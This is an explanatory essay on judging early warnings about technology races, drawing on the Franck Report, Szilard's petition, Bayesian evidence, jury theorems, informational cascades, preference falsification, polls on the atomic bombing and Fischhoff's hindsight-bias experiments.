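# Whether popularity and later vindication can show who was right about a technology race

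## What would it mean for an early warning to have been right?

A technology race is a contest in which each side speeds up a technology because it believes a rival may get there first. One kind of warning about such races is a *warning of danger*, a claim that the technology, or racing for it, will cause serious harm. The other is a *warning of falling behind*, a claim that a rival is ahead or soon will be, so one's own side must speed up. Governments and firms act on some of these warnings and overrule or ignore the rest. A *vindication* occurs when, a generation later, the general view comes to be that someone they overruled or ignored was right. The nuclear arms race has produced many vindications. One of its best-known warnings, the Franck Report of June 1945, was written before the race began.

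### The Franck Report and its claims

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War in the secret Manhattan Project. Its scientists had pressed for the programme because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished its main technical tasks, and some of its staff began to consider what would happen after the war, as von Hippel and Yoshida recount in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (2016). A committee of seven, led by the refugee German physicist James Franck, set out its conclusions in a secret memorandum dated 11 June, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

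The memorandum makes several kinds of claim, which need to be judged separately. The plainest is a testable forecast. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that the American monopoly could not last more than a few years. It argued that British scientists already knew most of the physics, that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, would very probably have uranium somewhere. It estimated that once the bomb became public, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

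The committee's claim about an arms race is harder to judge because it has two parts. The first is a forecast that, without effective international control, a race was "certain to ensue" after the bomb was first revealed. No such control came about, and the race followed. The second is a causal claim that a surprise attack on Japan would precipitate the race, because Russia and other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon, suddenly released it, and then proposed to abolish it.

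The race that followed Hiroshima does not test the committee's causal claim. The committee expected a race after *any* revelation without an agreement, even a harmless demonstration, so the race is consistent with the claim being either true or false. The timing does suggest a link. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) ordered the creation of a special body to supervise work on a bomb, and Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the bomb*, describes how Stalin pushed the programme forward after the bombing. But nobody observed the *counterfactual*, which is whether Stalin would have hurried any less if Washington had instead exploded the bomb over a barren island with Soviet delegates watching.

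The committee also claimed that more and better bombs "will not make us safe from sudden attack", because an attacker could hide bombs in American cities in advance, and because a rival that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. Seven weeks earlier, the head of the Manhattan Project had told the Secretary of War nearly the opposite. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) predicted that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and world peace more likely. Both are causal claims about how arsenals affect risk, and neither specifies a date or an event that would refute it. Franck and colleagues also made a prediction that is easier to test, that a nuclear arms race was "likely" to lead to war. No nuclear war has followed. Anyone who credits the committee with predicting the Soviet test of 1949 must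 also consider this prediction, though it is not obvious how much the absence of war should count against the word "likely".

The last part to assess is the recommendation to show the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations (then the wartime alliance against Germany and Japan), in a desert or on a barren island. A recommendation can be judged only as better or worse than the alternatives, not as true or false. This one also came with conditions. If the prospects for international control looked slight, the committee thought that even an early demonstration might be against American interests, and it preferred delay, which would lengthen the American lead. But if the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration, delay might be a mistake. This is sensible advice, but it covers so many possible futures that it would be difficult to show it was bad advice.

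### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist and a member of Franck's committee, made one more attempt in July. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Sixty-nine colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed with him. The petition also forecast that if rival powers came to hold such weapons without control, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". But its main claim was moral, that attacks on Japan "could not be justified" without first making that offer. In a letter of 4 July about the first version, Szilard told his fellow physicist Edward Teller that it rested on "purely moral considerations". Later events can bear on a moral claim, for instance by showing how many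 lives were at stake, but they cannot settle it the way the Soviet test settled the forecast about the monopoly.

Truman never read the petition. General Groves had insisted that it go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it went from Szilard to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. Groves did not pass it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret.

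The Franck Report fared a little better. Franck took it to Washington himself, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The museum doubts that Stimson ever saw the text, but he did receive its arguments. An assistant summarised them for him in a memorandum of 26 June, which is included in Burr's collection of original documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005). So the decision-makers overruled the report and never considered the petition. Because the petition's fate depended on how Groves handled his mail, it is not evidence of whether Szilard had a good argument.

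### Four questions inside "was he right?"

People who ask whether Franck or Szilard was right usually mean one of four things, or slide between them:

1. Did the predicted event happen?
2. Was the stated probability reasonable, given what the forecaster could know?
3. Was the reasoning sound?
4. Would the recommended policy have done better than the one that the decision-makers chose?

An early warning can be right in some ways and wrong in others, as an invented case shows. Two companies are racing to launch the first hydrogen ferry. An engineer at one of them tells her board that there is a 10% chance of a serious fire in the first year because the tank valves leak in cold weather, and she asks the board to delay the launch until summer. The board launches in January, and the ferry burns in March, so the event she warned about happened. Her 10% estimate was also reasonable, since four of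 the forty previous experimental ferries had caught fire in their first year. But an inquiry finds that the valves were fine and that a badly wired battery started the fire. Newspapers still call her a prophet, although her reasoning was wrong and her policy would probably not have helped, since a ferry launched in summer would have had the same battery.

Suppose the battery had happened to hold, so that there was no fire and the newspapers called her an alarmist. Her 10% estimate would be just as reasonable, her theory about the valves just as mistaken, and waiting for summer no better a remedy. Only the answer to whether the fire happened would change, and nobody would hold the inquiry that would have exposed her mistake about the valves.

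The Franck Report's record is similarly mixed. The monopoly ended roughly when the report predicted. The committee's confidence also looks reasonable, and others shared it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, had written to Stimson in September 1944 about the limits of secrecy and the danger of a global arms race. Some officials were much less worried; *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races, mentions an American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade. The committee's reasoning is more doubtful. It argued from shared scientific knowledge that competent physicists would retrace the path by themselves within a few years. *Are you really in a race?* instead credits the four-year Soviet catch-up to "immense espionage" against the Manhattan Project. If that is correct, the committee got the date right partly for the wrong reason, but its practical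 conclusion that secrecy would not protect the monopoly for long still holds.

Whether the policy would have done better depends first on its purpose. The War Department put the question to a Scientific Panel of four physicists, who replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that this reply addressed a different proposal. Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to allied governments to prepare for arms control, while the panel imagined showing it to Japan to force a surrender. A demonstration could fail to end the war and still slow the arms race, or the reverse.

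The panel gave some thought to the longer term. It leaned towards colleagues who thought that immediate use would improve international prospects, a causal claim that contradicts the committee's. Arthur Compton, who sat on the panel, had made a related point in his covering note to the Franck Report. He wrote that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would bring. The argument has some merit. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to the committee, doubt that a demonstration would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of the two destroyed cities did. They also ask whether restraint and an offer of international control would have forestalled the race. Given Stalin's paranoia, they answer "perhaps not", but they concede that nobody will ever know for sure.

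Szilard signed the report, but he later played down its proposal to demonstrate the bomb. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a 1960 interview in which he said he did not believe the demonstration had been "the real issue" and that the United States should have negotiated with Japan. The arms race confirmed the committee's prediction, but it does not establish whether the policy it recommended was right.

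### Before the fact and after it

The terms *ex ante* and *ex post* help to keep these questions apart. An ex ante judgment of a warning uses only what people could know at the time of the decision, while an ex post judgment also uses knowledge of what followed. Whether the event happened is an ex post question by definition. Whether the probability was reasonable is an ex ante question, and so, for the most part, is whether the reasoning was sound, although later evidence can expose a false premise that nobody could have spotted. The policy question can be asked either way, and the answers may differ, since the course that was the better bet in June 1945 may not be the one that would in fact have turned out better.

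The distinction also applies to warnings of falling behind, and Szilard gave both kinds of warning. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to start work on the bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme, so ex post the race Szilard feared did not exist. Ex ante his fear is much easier to defend, since he could not have known what Germany would decide. A reader who forgives that error because the evidence of the day supported it, but judges his 1945 warnings only by what happened next, is applying inconsistent standards, as is a reader who does the reverse.

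### When a verdict counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, can be used to judge whether a later observation supports a claim over its rival. It multiplies the *prior odds*, the odds given to the claim against its rival before the observation, by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The result is the *posterior odds*, the odds after the observation.

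> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Franck Report's causal claim, that the surprise attack brought on the arms race, competes with the claim that Moscow would have raced after any revelation of the bomb. Someone who finds the two equally plausible has prior odds of 1 to 1. She then learns of the Soviet decree of 20 August 1945. If she would have put the chance of such a prompt decree at 90% under the first claim and 75% under the second, the likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, and her posterior odds are 1.2 to 1. Although the decree looks dramatic, it raises her probability that the attack brought on the race only from 50% to about 55%.

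By comparison, suppose the archives turned up a note from July 1945 in which Stalin agrees to accept inspectors if the Americans hold off. If she thinks such a note has a 20% chance of existing on the first claim and a 2% chance on the second, the ratio is 10, and the same even odds become 10 to 1, or about 91%. The note is strong evidence because it is much less probable on the second claim than on the first, even though it was improbable on both.

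Popularity, like a later verdict, is evidence that a policy was wise only if it is more probable when the policy was wise than when it was not. If the same share of people would have approved either way, their approval does not change the odds that the policy was wise, however large that share is. For example, Von Hippel and Yoshida describe the popular American view since the war that the atomic bombs of 6 and 9 August 1945 brought about the Japanese surrender of 15 August. They also report a strong view among historians that the Soviet attack on Manchuria mattered more. An ordinary newspaper reader who saw the surrender follow the bombs within days would probably have formed the popular view whichever account was true. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

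The verdict in favour of the scientists faces the same difficulty. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, describes how the report reached the public. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of it, asked the army to declassify it in January 1946, during a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The officer who passed on the request supposed that the aim was to show that the scientists had recognised the problems before the bombs were dropped. The army censored the report, and it was published that May. A committee that had forecast a thirty-year monopoly and a grateful Russia would have had much less reason to ask for its report to be released. Most famous warnings have gone through some filtering of this kind, so we would be fairly likely to find a prescient-looking document even if scientists' warnings were, on the whole, no better than anyone else's.

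In *Eighty Year Ago*, Cirincione presents the arms race as a consequence the scientists foresaw, and says their warnings were ignored. He may well be right. But he is a long-standing critic of nuclear arsenals and would probably have reached that verdict whether or not a demonstration in the desert would have changed Stalin's mind, so his verdict alone should change a reader's view very little. It would be stronger evidence if a historian who had defended the surprise attack for thirty years changed sides after reading the Soviet files, because she would be unlikely to do so unless they contained something persuasive.

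## Does the popularity of a race show that it is wise?

### The case for trusting a majority

The best argument for trusting a popular policy rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three people vote on a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they decide independently. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for each voter alone. With 101 such voters the probability is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as more voters join.

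If one such voter approves of a race, the likelihood ratio in favor of the race being wise is 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If a majority of 101 such voters approves, the ratio is about 0.98 to 0.02, or roughly 50. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 98% sure that the race was wise. If real publics were like this, a lone objector such as Szilard would nearly always be mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists three conditions for the theorem to apply. There must be a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong. The voters must also be statistically independent, so that learning that one of them is right does not change the probability that another is.

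By the same arithmetic, if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong, increasingly so as the group grows. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.352 in a group of three and about 0.02 in a group of 101. Even sensible people fall below 50% when the evidence on a question is misleading, and in a technology race they often cannot tell that it is.

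### Many voters, one briefing

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a secret ballot does not make votes independent, even though it stops voters from copying each other. Anything that influences several voters at once makes their errors correlated. Two voters who never meet may still have read the same witness statement, and if the witness lied, both are likely to be wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a government briefs its citizens on a rival's weapons programme. Such briefings are sound 70% of the time, and each citizen who hears a sound one has an 80% chance of reaching the right view about whether to race. The other 30% are misleading, and the chance falls to 20%. On average, a citizen is right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Because the citizens all hear the same briefing, a majority of 101 of them is right about 70% of the time. Nearly every majority that hears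 a sound briefing is right, and nearly every majority that hears a misleading one is wrong. A million citizens would do no better. If the 101 citizens were independent, with the same average, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio of their approval is therefore about 2.3 (0.7 to 0.3), instead of the well over 100 it would be if they were independent.

The public tends to judge a race without the relevant facts, because governments keep them secret and release only a few through official channels. When pollsters first asked Americans about the atomic bombing, in August 1945, the Franck Report was still classified, and hardly anyone outside the government knew that scientists had proposed a demonstration. Officials conducted the 1949 debate on the hydrogen bomb in secret, so the public could not form a view until it was over. A decade later, voters who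 worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union could not check whether it existed.

Experts can share a misleading source too. The refugee physicists who feared a German bomb were far better informed than the public, and many of them agreed. But much of their agreement came from the same few facts, above all that German scientists had discovered fission, so fifty worried physicists in 1940 should not have counted as fifty separate pieces of evidence that Germany was ahead.

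Fear and patriotism also act on many people at once. A frightened public may well be right if the danger is real, but its members will tend to be right or wrong together. A surge of support after an enemy's success, such as a first test or a launch, therefore adds less information than the same number of independent judgments would, because most of the new supporters are reacting to a single event that everyone has already seen.

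### How a cascade forms

Voters who each have private information can still lose their independence by watching one another. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. All of them know that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%. Each has also received a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first.

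She goes to A. The second person infers from this that the first tip favoured A. His own favours B, so the two cancel, and he falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. He would have gone to A whichever tip he had received, so the third person learns nothing from his choice. She is in the same position he was in and also chooses A. All hundred people act rationally and eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed his own tip, the third would have had two tips for B against one for A, and she and everyone after her would have gone to B.

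In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model and named the phenomenon an *informational cascade*. A cascade begins when it is rational for someone who has seen what others did to do the same, whatever her own information suggests. Suppose, for example, that a company's directors announce in turn whether they want to enter a race. Entering is equally likely to be wise or unwise, and each director has a private hint that is right 60% of the time.

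1. Ann speaks first and follows her hint. She says yes, so everyone knows that her hint favoured entering.
2. Bob says yes if his hint agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that he says yes.
3. Carol knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh a single hint against, so she says yes whatever her own hint was.
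4. Dan realises that Carol would have said yes in any case. He has learned nothing from her, so he reasons as she did and says yes. So does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out, and Carol would have had only her own hint to go on, as Ann did. But with hints of this quality, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten directors have spoken is less than one in a thousand.

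The cascade may be for entering or against it, and it may be mistaken. In a later survey of the field, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the probability that it is correct, where *p* is the accuracy of each hint:

> P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With *p* at 0.6, this comes to 0.96/1.52, or about 0.63. So a board of a thousand directors who speak in turn will almost certainly be nearly unanimous, and it will be right about 63% of the time. The likelihood ratio of its verdict is 0.63 to 0.37, or about 1.7. The ratio is 1.5 for a single director and 1.8 for a majority of three who answer independently. Three independent opinions are therefore slightly stronger evidence of whether the race is wise than a thousand opinions in a cascade.

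The problem arises when people see what others chose but not why. If the directors read out their hints as well as their votes, the evidence would accumulate, and later speakers would almost surely reach the right answer. Outsiders to a weapons race can usually see that a government has enlarged its programme, and perhaps that an ally has followed, but not the classified intelligence behind either decision. A third government may then count the two decisions as separate signs that the technology matters, when the second government knew nothing that the first did not.

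It also matters who speaks first. If Ann speaks first and is known to have slightly better information than the rest, Bob and everybody else defer to her, and the board's verdict contains only her information. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their survey that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, are said to have voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following their elders. A cabinet that hears from its most respected general first when it discusses a race encourages the others to defer.

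Cascades are also fragile. Because everyone in a cascade knows that it rests on very little information, a modest piece of new public information can break it, and opinion may swing the other way. Support for a race and a sudden collapse in that support can therefore both rest on little information, which makes both weak evidence of whether the race was wise.

Unlike the directors in the model, real directors argue, give their reasons, and can choose a small programme instead of all or nothing. According to the survey, when people can make fine adjustments, their choices usually reveal some of what they know and a complete cascade need not form, though learning may still be very slow. The basic model also leaves out the fact that in a race, one side's decision changes what the others stand to gain or lose. A country that starts a bomb programme because its neighbour has one may simply be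 afraid of the neighbour's bomb, without inferring anything from the neighbour's judgment. In that case, the number of countries in the race is even weaker evidence of whether the first was wise to begin.

### Running the same market eight times

Each technology race happens only once, so nobody can check how much of its popularity depended on who happened to speak first. The sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) were able to check this for pop music, using a website where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds", and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

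The eight worlds produced different hits, so popularity did not simply reflect quality. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the correlation between the worlds' popularity rankings was very low, though positive. Hits were also bigger where visitors could see the counts. Quality still mattered to some extent. Songs that did best among visitors who could not see the counts seldom flopped elsewhere, and songs that did worst among those visitors seldom became hits, but the success of the songs in between was hard to predict.

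The song-download experiment shows how much a crowd's verdict can depend on its first few members when people see each other's choices. It does not measure how often the public is mistaken about weapons, because there is no correct answer about which song is best, and a visitor who downloads a dull one loses very little. If crowds judge policies in a similar way, popularity should be most useful for ruling out very bad policies and of little use for choosing between two defensible ones. Most disputes about races are between defensible policies, with competent people on both sides.

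### When people hide what they think

People in a cascade believe what they say, even though they adopted the belief from others. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) describes a different problem, *preference falsification*, in which people say things they do not believe. He distinguishes the private preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the public preference she expresses when others are watching.

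In Kuran's model, a person deciding which side to support in public weighs the effect on her reputation and the discomfort of misrepresenting her views. The effect on her reputation depends on how many others are on each side, because a larger side can reward its supporters better. The discomfort grows with the distance between what she thinks and what she says. She ignores the effect on policy because one voice is too small to change it. A policy can therefore have wide public support that few people privately share, and a slight change may be enough to destroy that support.

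Suppose a minister has ten advisers on whether to speed up a weapons programme, and nine of them privately think it a mistake. One of the nine will say so whatever the others do. Two will object only if at least two others already have, and the remaining six need at least three, four, five, six, seven and eight others respectively. The first adviser objects, nobody joins her, and the minister, counting silence as support, records nine to one in favour. Now suppose one of the two advisers who needed two others needs only one. He joins the first objector, which gives the next adviser the two she needs, and each new objection prompts another until all nine have spoken. The minister now records nine to one against, though nobody's opinion of the programme has changed.

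Kuran's cases were revolutions. In September 1977 a CIA study described the Shah of Iran's position as very secure, and sixteen months later he had fled. Kuran did not study technology races, so applying his idea to them takes some inference. But speaking out is clearly risky when the country is at war, when a scientist's job depends on a security clearance, or when colleagues treat doubt as disloyalty. The riskier it is to dissent, the less a reader can infer from a lack of dissent.

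The two mechanisms often work together. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a vivid event can start a chain in which some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and some repeat it because they fear disapproval. This talk makes examples of the danger easier to recall, and people tend to judge a danger more likely when examples come to mind easily. Activists and officials who understand the process can start it deliberately. Someone who wanted a larger missile budget, for example, could take advantage of repeated news coverage of a rival country's launch.

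Kuran and Sunstein were mainly concerned with warnings of danger, though. Their examples of costly errors include the panics over toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, and over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They think such campaigns sometimes do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and sometimes produce expensive rules against minor risks. So the popularity of a warning should be discounted as much as the popularity of a race. The same is true of petitions. The seventy signatures on Szilard's, including his own, were not seventy independent assessments, because people signing a petition can usually see the earlier names and may be reluctant to refuse a colleague.

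### Asking people what others will say

Pollsters can recover some of the information that a simple majority vote loses. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person which answer she thinks is right and what share of the others she expects to choose each answer. The analyst then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people chose than the group had predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

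The earlier invented case of the two ferry companies shows why this can work. Suppose one company asks a hundred employees whether its rival will be ready to launch by spring. Most have read the rival's confident press release, but 35 have also heard from a supplier that the rival has not yet ordered its fuel tanks. Those 35 answer no, and the other 65 answer yes. The 65 expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and on average they predict 85% yes. The 35 know that most of their colleagues have seen only the press release, so they predict 70% yes. The average prediction across all hundred is about 80% yes and 20% no. Since "no" got 35%, well above its predicted 20%, the method selects "no", the better-informed minority's answer.

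The method works because people who know something unusual also tend to know that it is unusual. Without the second question, the company would have counted the press release 65 times. But the method requires some informed people in the sample, and a poll of the general public about a secret programme may include none. It also requires honest answers, which people who are hiding their views will not give unless the poll is anonymous. And it works only for questions with a right answer, so it could help to settle whether a rival is ahead but not how much risk of war a country should accept to stay level.

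### The record of the polls

Ordinary opinion polls include only the first question, and American polls on nuclear weapons began in the weeks when the first bombs were dropped. The longest series is about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Gallup (2005) lists its results over sixty years, and Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) adds two later surveys.

| Date | Answer in favour | In favour | Against | No opinion or not sure | How people answered |
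|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | "approve" | 85% | 10% | 5% | face to face |
| July 1990 | "approve" | 53% | 41% | 6% | by telephone |
| July 1995 | "approve" | 59% | 35% | 6% | by telephone |
| July 2005 | "approve" | 57% | 38% | 5% | by telephone |
| 2015 | "justified" | 56% | 34% | "not sure" not offered | by telephone |
| June 2025 | "justified" | 35% | 31% | 33% | online or by telephone |

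Support for the bombing appears to have fallen sharply between 1945 and 1990, but most of the apparent second fall, after 2015, is doubtful. The 2025 survey was the first of these surveys to offer "not sure" as an explicit choice, and a third of respondents chose it. Opposition slipped from 34% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share who called the bombing justified fell from 62% to 53%, a drop of 9 points, compared with 21 points in the headline figures. Even this comparison is rough, because some groups chose "not sure" more often than others. Pew Research Center found that 43% of women chose it, compared with 22% of men.

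The first drop is too large for wording alone to explain, but wording may have contributed. In 1945 Gallup asked about "the new atomic bomb", while in later surveys it reminded people of the event and asked them to look back. Approving of something is also not quite the same as considering it justified. The interview method may matter too. People with doubts in August 1945 had to admit them to an interviewer face to face, while most people who answer an online form are in a situation much closer to Kuran's secret ballot. Nobody can tell how many of the 85% said they approved out of politeness or patriotism.

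It is unclear whether the 1945 respondents already knew how the war would end, because Gallup gives conflicting dates for the poll. Its 2005 table lists 10–15 August, when the surrender was still in doubt or only just announced. On another page, Gallup dates the poll to 24–29 August, well after the announcement, and suggests that the surrender explains much of the approval. If the later dates are right, the poll measured how people felt about a bombing that victory had followed, which is weak evidence of how they would have judged the decision beforehand.

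The bombing was also a single act, and someone could approve of it and still dread a race. In the same August poll, according to Gallup, 69% called the development of the bomb a good thing and 17% called it a bad thing. By June 1998, 36% called it good and 61% called it bad. George Gallup explained the first result by saying that people credited the bomb with ending the war and expected useful atomic energy to follow. Respondents in 1998 were looking back on fifty years of hydrogen bombs, missiles and crises. The two results need not contradict each other, since respondents were in effect judging different things. But anyone who took the 69% as a sign that developing the bomb was wise would have to take the 61% as a sign that it was not, even though the decision itself had not changed.

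Most Americans did not want to keep using the weapon. In October 1945, about two months after the 85% result, nearly 70% believed atomic weapons should never be used again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* In August 1950, when American-led forces in Korea were retreating and faced possible defeat, Gallup asked whether the United States should use the atom bomb there. Sixty percent said no and 28% said yes.

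In November 1951, when Gallup asked whether United Nations forces should use the atomic bomb on "enemy military targets in Korea", 40% said yes and another 10% gave a qualified yes. Gallup says it cannot tell whether opinion had shifted or whether mentioning military targets or the United Nations made the idea more acceptable. When the same survey asked people in an open-ended question what the country should do next in Korea, only 9% suggested atomic weapons. Measured support was therefore up to 50% when the pollster raised the subject, but 9% when respondents had to raise it themselves.

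Some races went ahead without much public enthusiasm. The space historian Roger Launius (2003) gathered the polls on the American race to the Moon in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*. Through most of the 1960s, a majority did not think Apollo was worth the cost, even though many people now remember it as a project that united the country. The main exception in the polls came in July 1969, at the time of the first landing. If unpopularity is a reason to think a race unwise, people had that reason to doubt Apollo almost until the Americans won.

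During the nuclear build-up of the early 1980s, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that they favoured a nuclear freeze, an agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration opposed the freeze and continued the build-up. Support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or might be left with an advantage.

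These cases include a popular weapon, an unpopular race and a weapon whose popularity reversed. They are too few to show whether popular races tend to be wiser than unpopular ones, and any such comparison would also need agreement on which races were wise. They do show that measured support depends heavily on the date and the question. In polls two months apart, 85% approved of the bombing and nearly 70% opposed ever repeating it.

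### Does a majority make a race legitimate?

A democrat might object that if most citizens want their country to race, the government has good reason to race, and it is arrogant to ask whether the majority is right. The objection has some merit, because a majority may be entitled to make a decision that turns out to be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems deal only with whether a decision is correct by some outside standard, and leave aside people's right to take part in it.

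But a right to decide is not evidence about what will happen. Whether to race depends partly on facts, such as how close the rival is and whether an agreement could be verified, and partly on values, such as how much risk to foreigners a country may accept to protect its own soldiers. Answers to "Do you approve?" combine judgments about both. People are the best available source on their own values, and a poll that records those values accurately is good evidence of them. But the same people may have no evidence about facts that a government has classified, or about what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

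The 2005 Gallup survey helps slightly to separate people's values from their beliefs about consequences, because it asked the same people about both approval and consequences. Of all respondents, 57% approved of the bombing, 80% thought that it had saved American lives by shortening the war, and 41% thought that it had saved more Japanese lives than it cost. So at least 23% believed that it saved American lives but did not approve, and at least 16% approved without believing that it saved Japanese lives on balance. For these people, a belief about consequences did not settle whether they approved, so their answers show something about what they value. Whether the bombing saved American lives depends on how the war would have gone without it, and historians with access to the archives still disagree about that. The fact that 80% of respondents thought it did adds almost nothing to the historians'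 evidence.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 69% of respondents said the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, and 10% said it had made the world safer. When asked about the United States itself, 47% said less safe and 26% said safer. The Franck committee and General Groves disagreed on roughly this question in 1945. The survey cannot show which of them was right, because no respondent has seen how the past eighty years would have gone without nuclear weapons. A government should still take the 69% seriously, as a sign that most of its citizens see these weapons as a threat and might accept some sacrifice to reduce it.

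Many expressions of support are conditional. A voter who wants to race because officials say that the rival is ahead has authorised her government to race if the rival is ahead. Most supporters of the freeze wanted one if the Soviet Union would keep to it. In both cases, voters decided what to do if a condition held and left others to find out whether it did. If the officials' intelligence was wrong, more votes would not have corrected it.

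## Why does an outcome look foreseeable once it is known?

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable or more inevitable once one knows it. (Outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, is a separate problem.) When Gallup polled Americans about the atomic bombing in 1990, respondents already knew how the war had ended 45 years earlier. People who read the Franck Report today know that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and that no nuclear war has followed so far. Anyone who judges an old warning has to work out what a minister or a scientist could have known at the time, while already knowing what happened afterward.

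### The war between the British and the Gurkhas

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this problem for his doctorate in Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, he describes giving students a 150-word passage about a war that few of them would have heard of. In November 1814 the British governor-general of India sent an army against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and knew the mountains. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and their officers learned caution only after several defeats.

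There were five groups of twenty students. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence that reported one of four possible endings as fact, a different one for each group. The British actually won, so three of these groups read a false ending. Fischhoff asked all the students how probable each ending had been, in light of the passage.

| Ending | Average probability from students told no ending | Average probability from students told that this ending happened |
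|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the Gurkha story again with a second set of students, and also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told of an ending gave it a higher average probability than students who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Very few students called an ending certain, but most thought it had been more likely than it seemed to people who did not know it.

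The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each sentence of the passage for relevance on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won gave the sentence about officers learning caution an average of 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. The sentence matters more in a story about a British victory, because there the defeats taught the army how to win instead of just adding to its losses.

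In a second experiment, Fischhoff told eighty students an ending for each story and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. They largely failed to do so. For 13 of the 16 reported endings, their average was still higher than that of students who had not known the ending, and the average rise was 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not been told the ending, and the rise was 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to judging a government that ignored a warning, because the judge has to reconstruct how things looked to somebody else.

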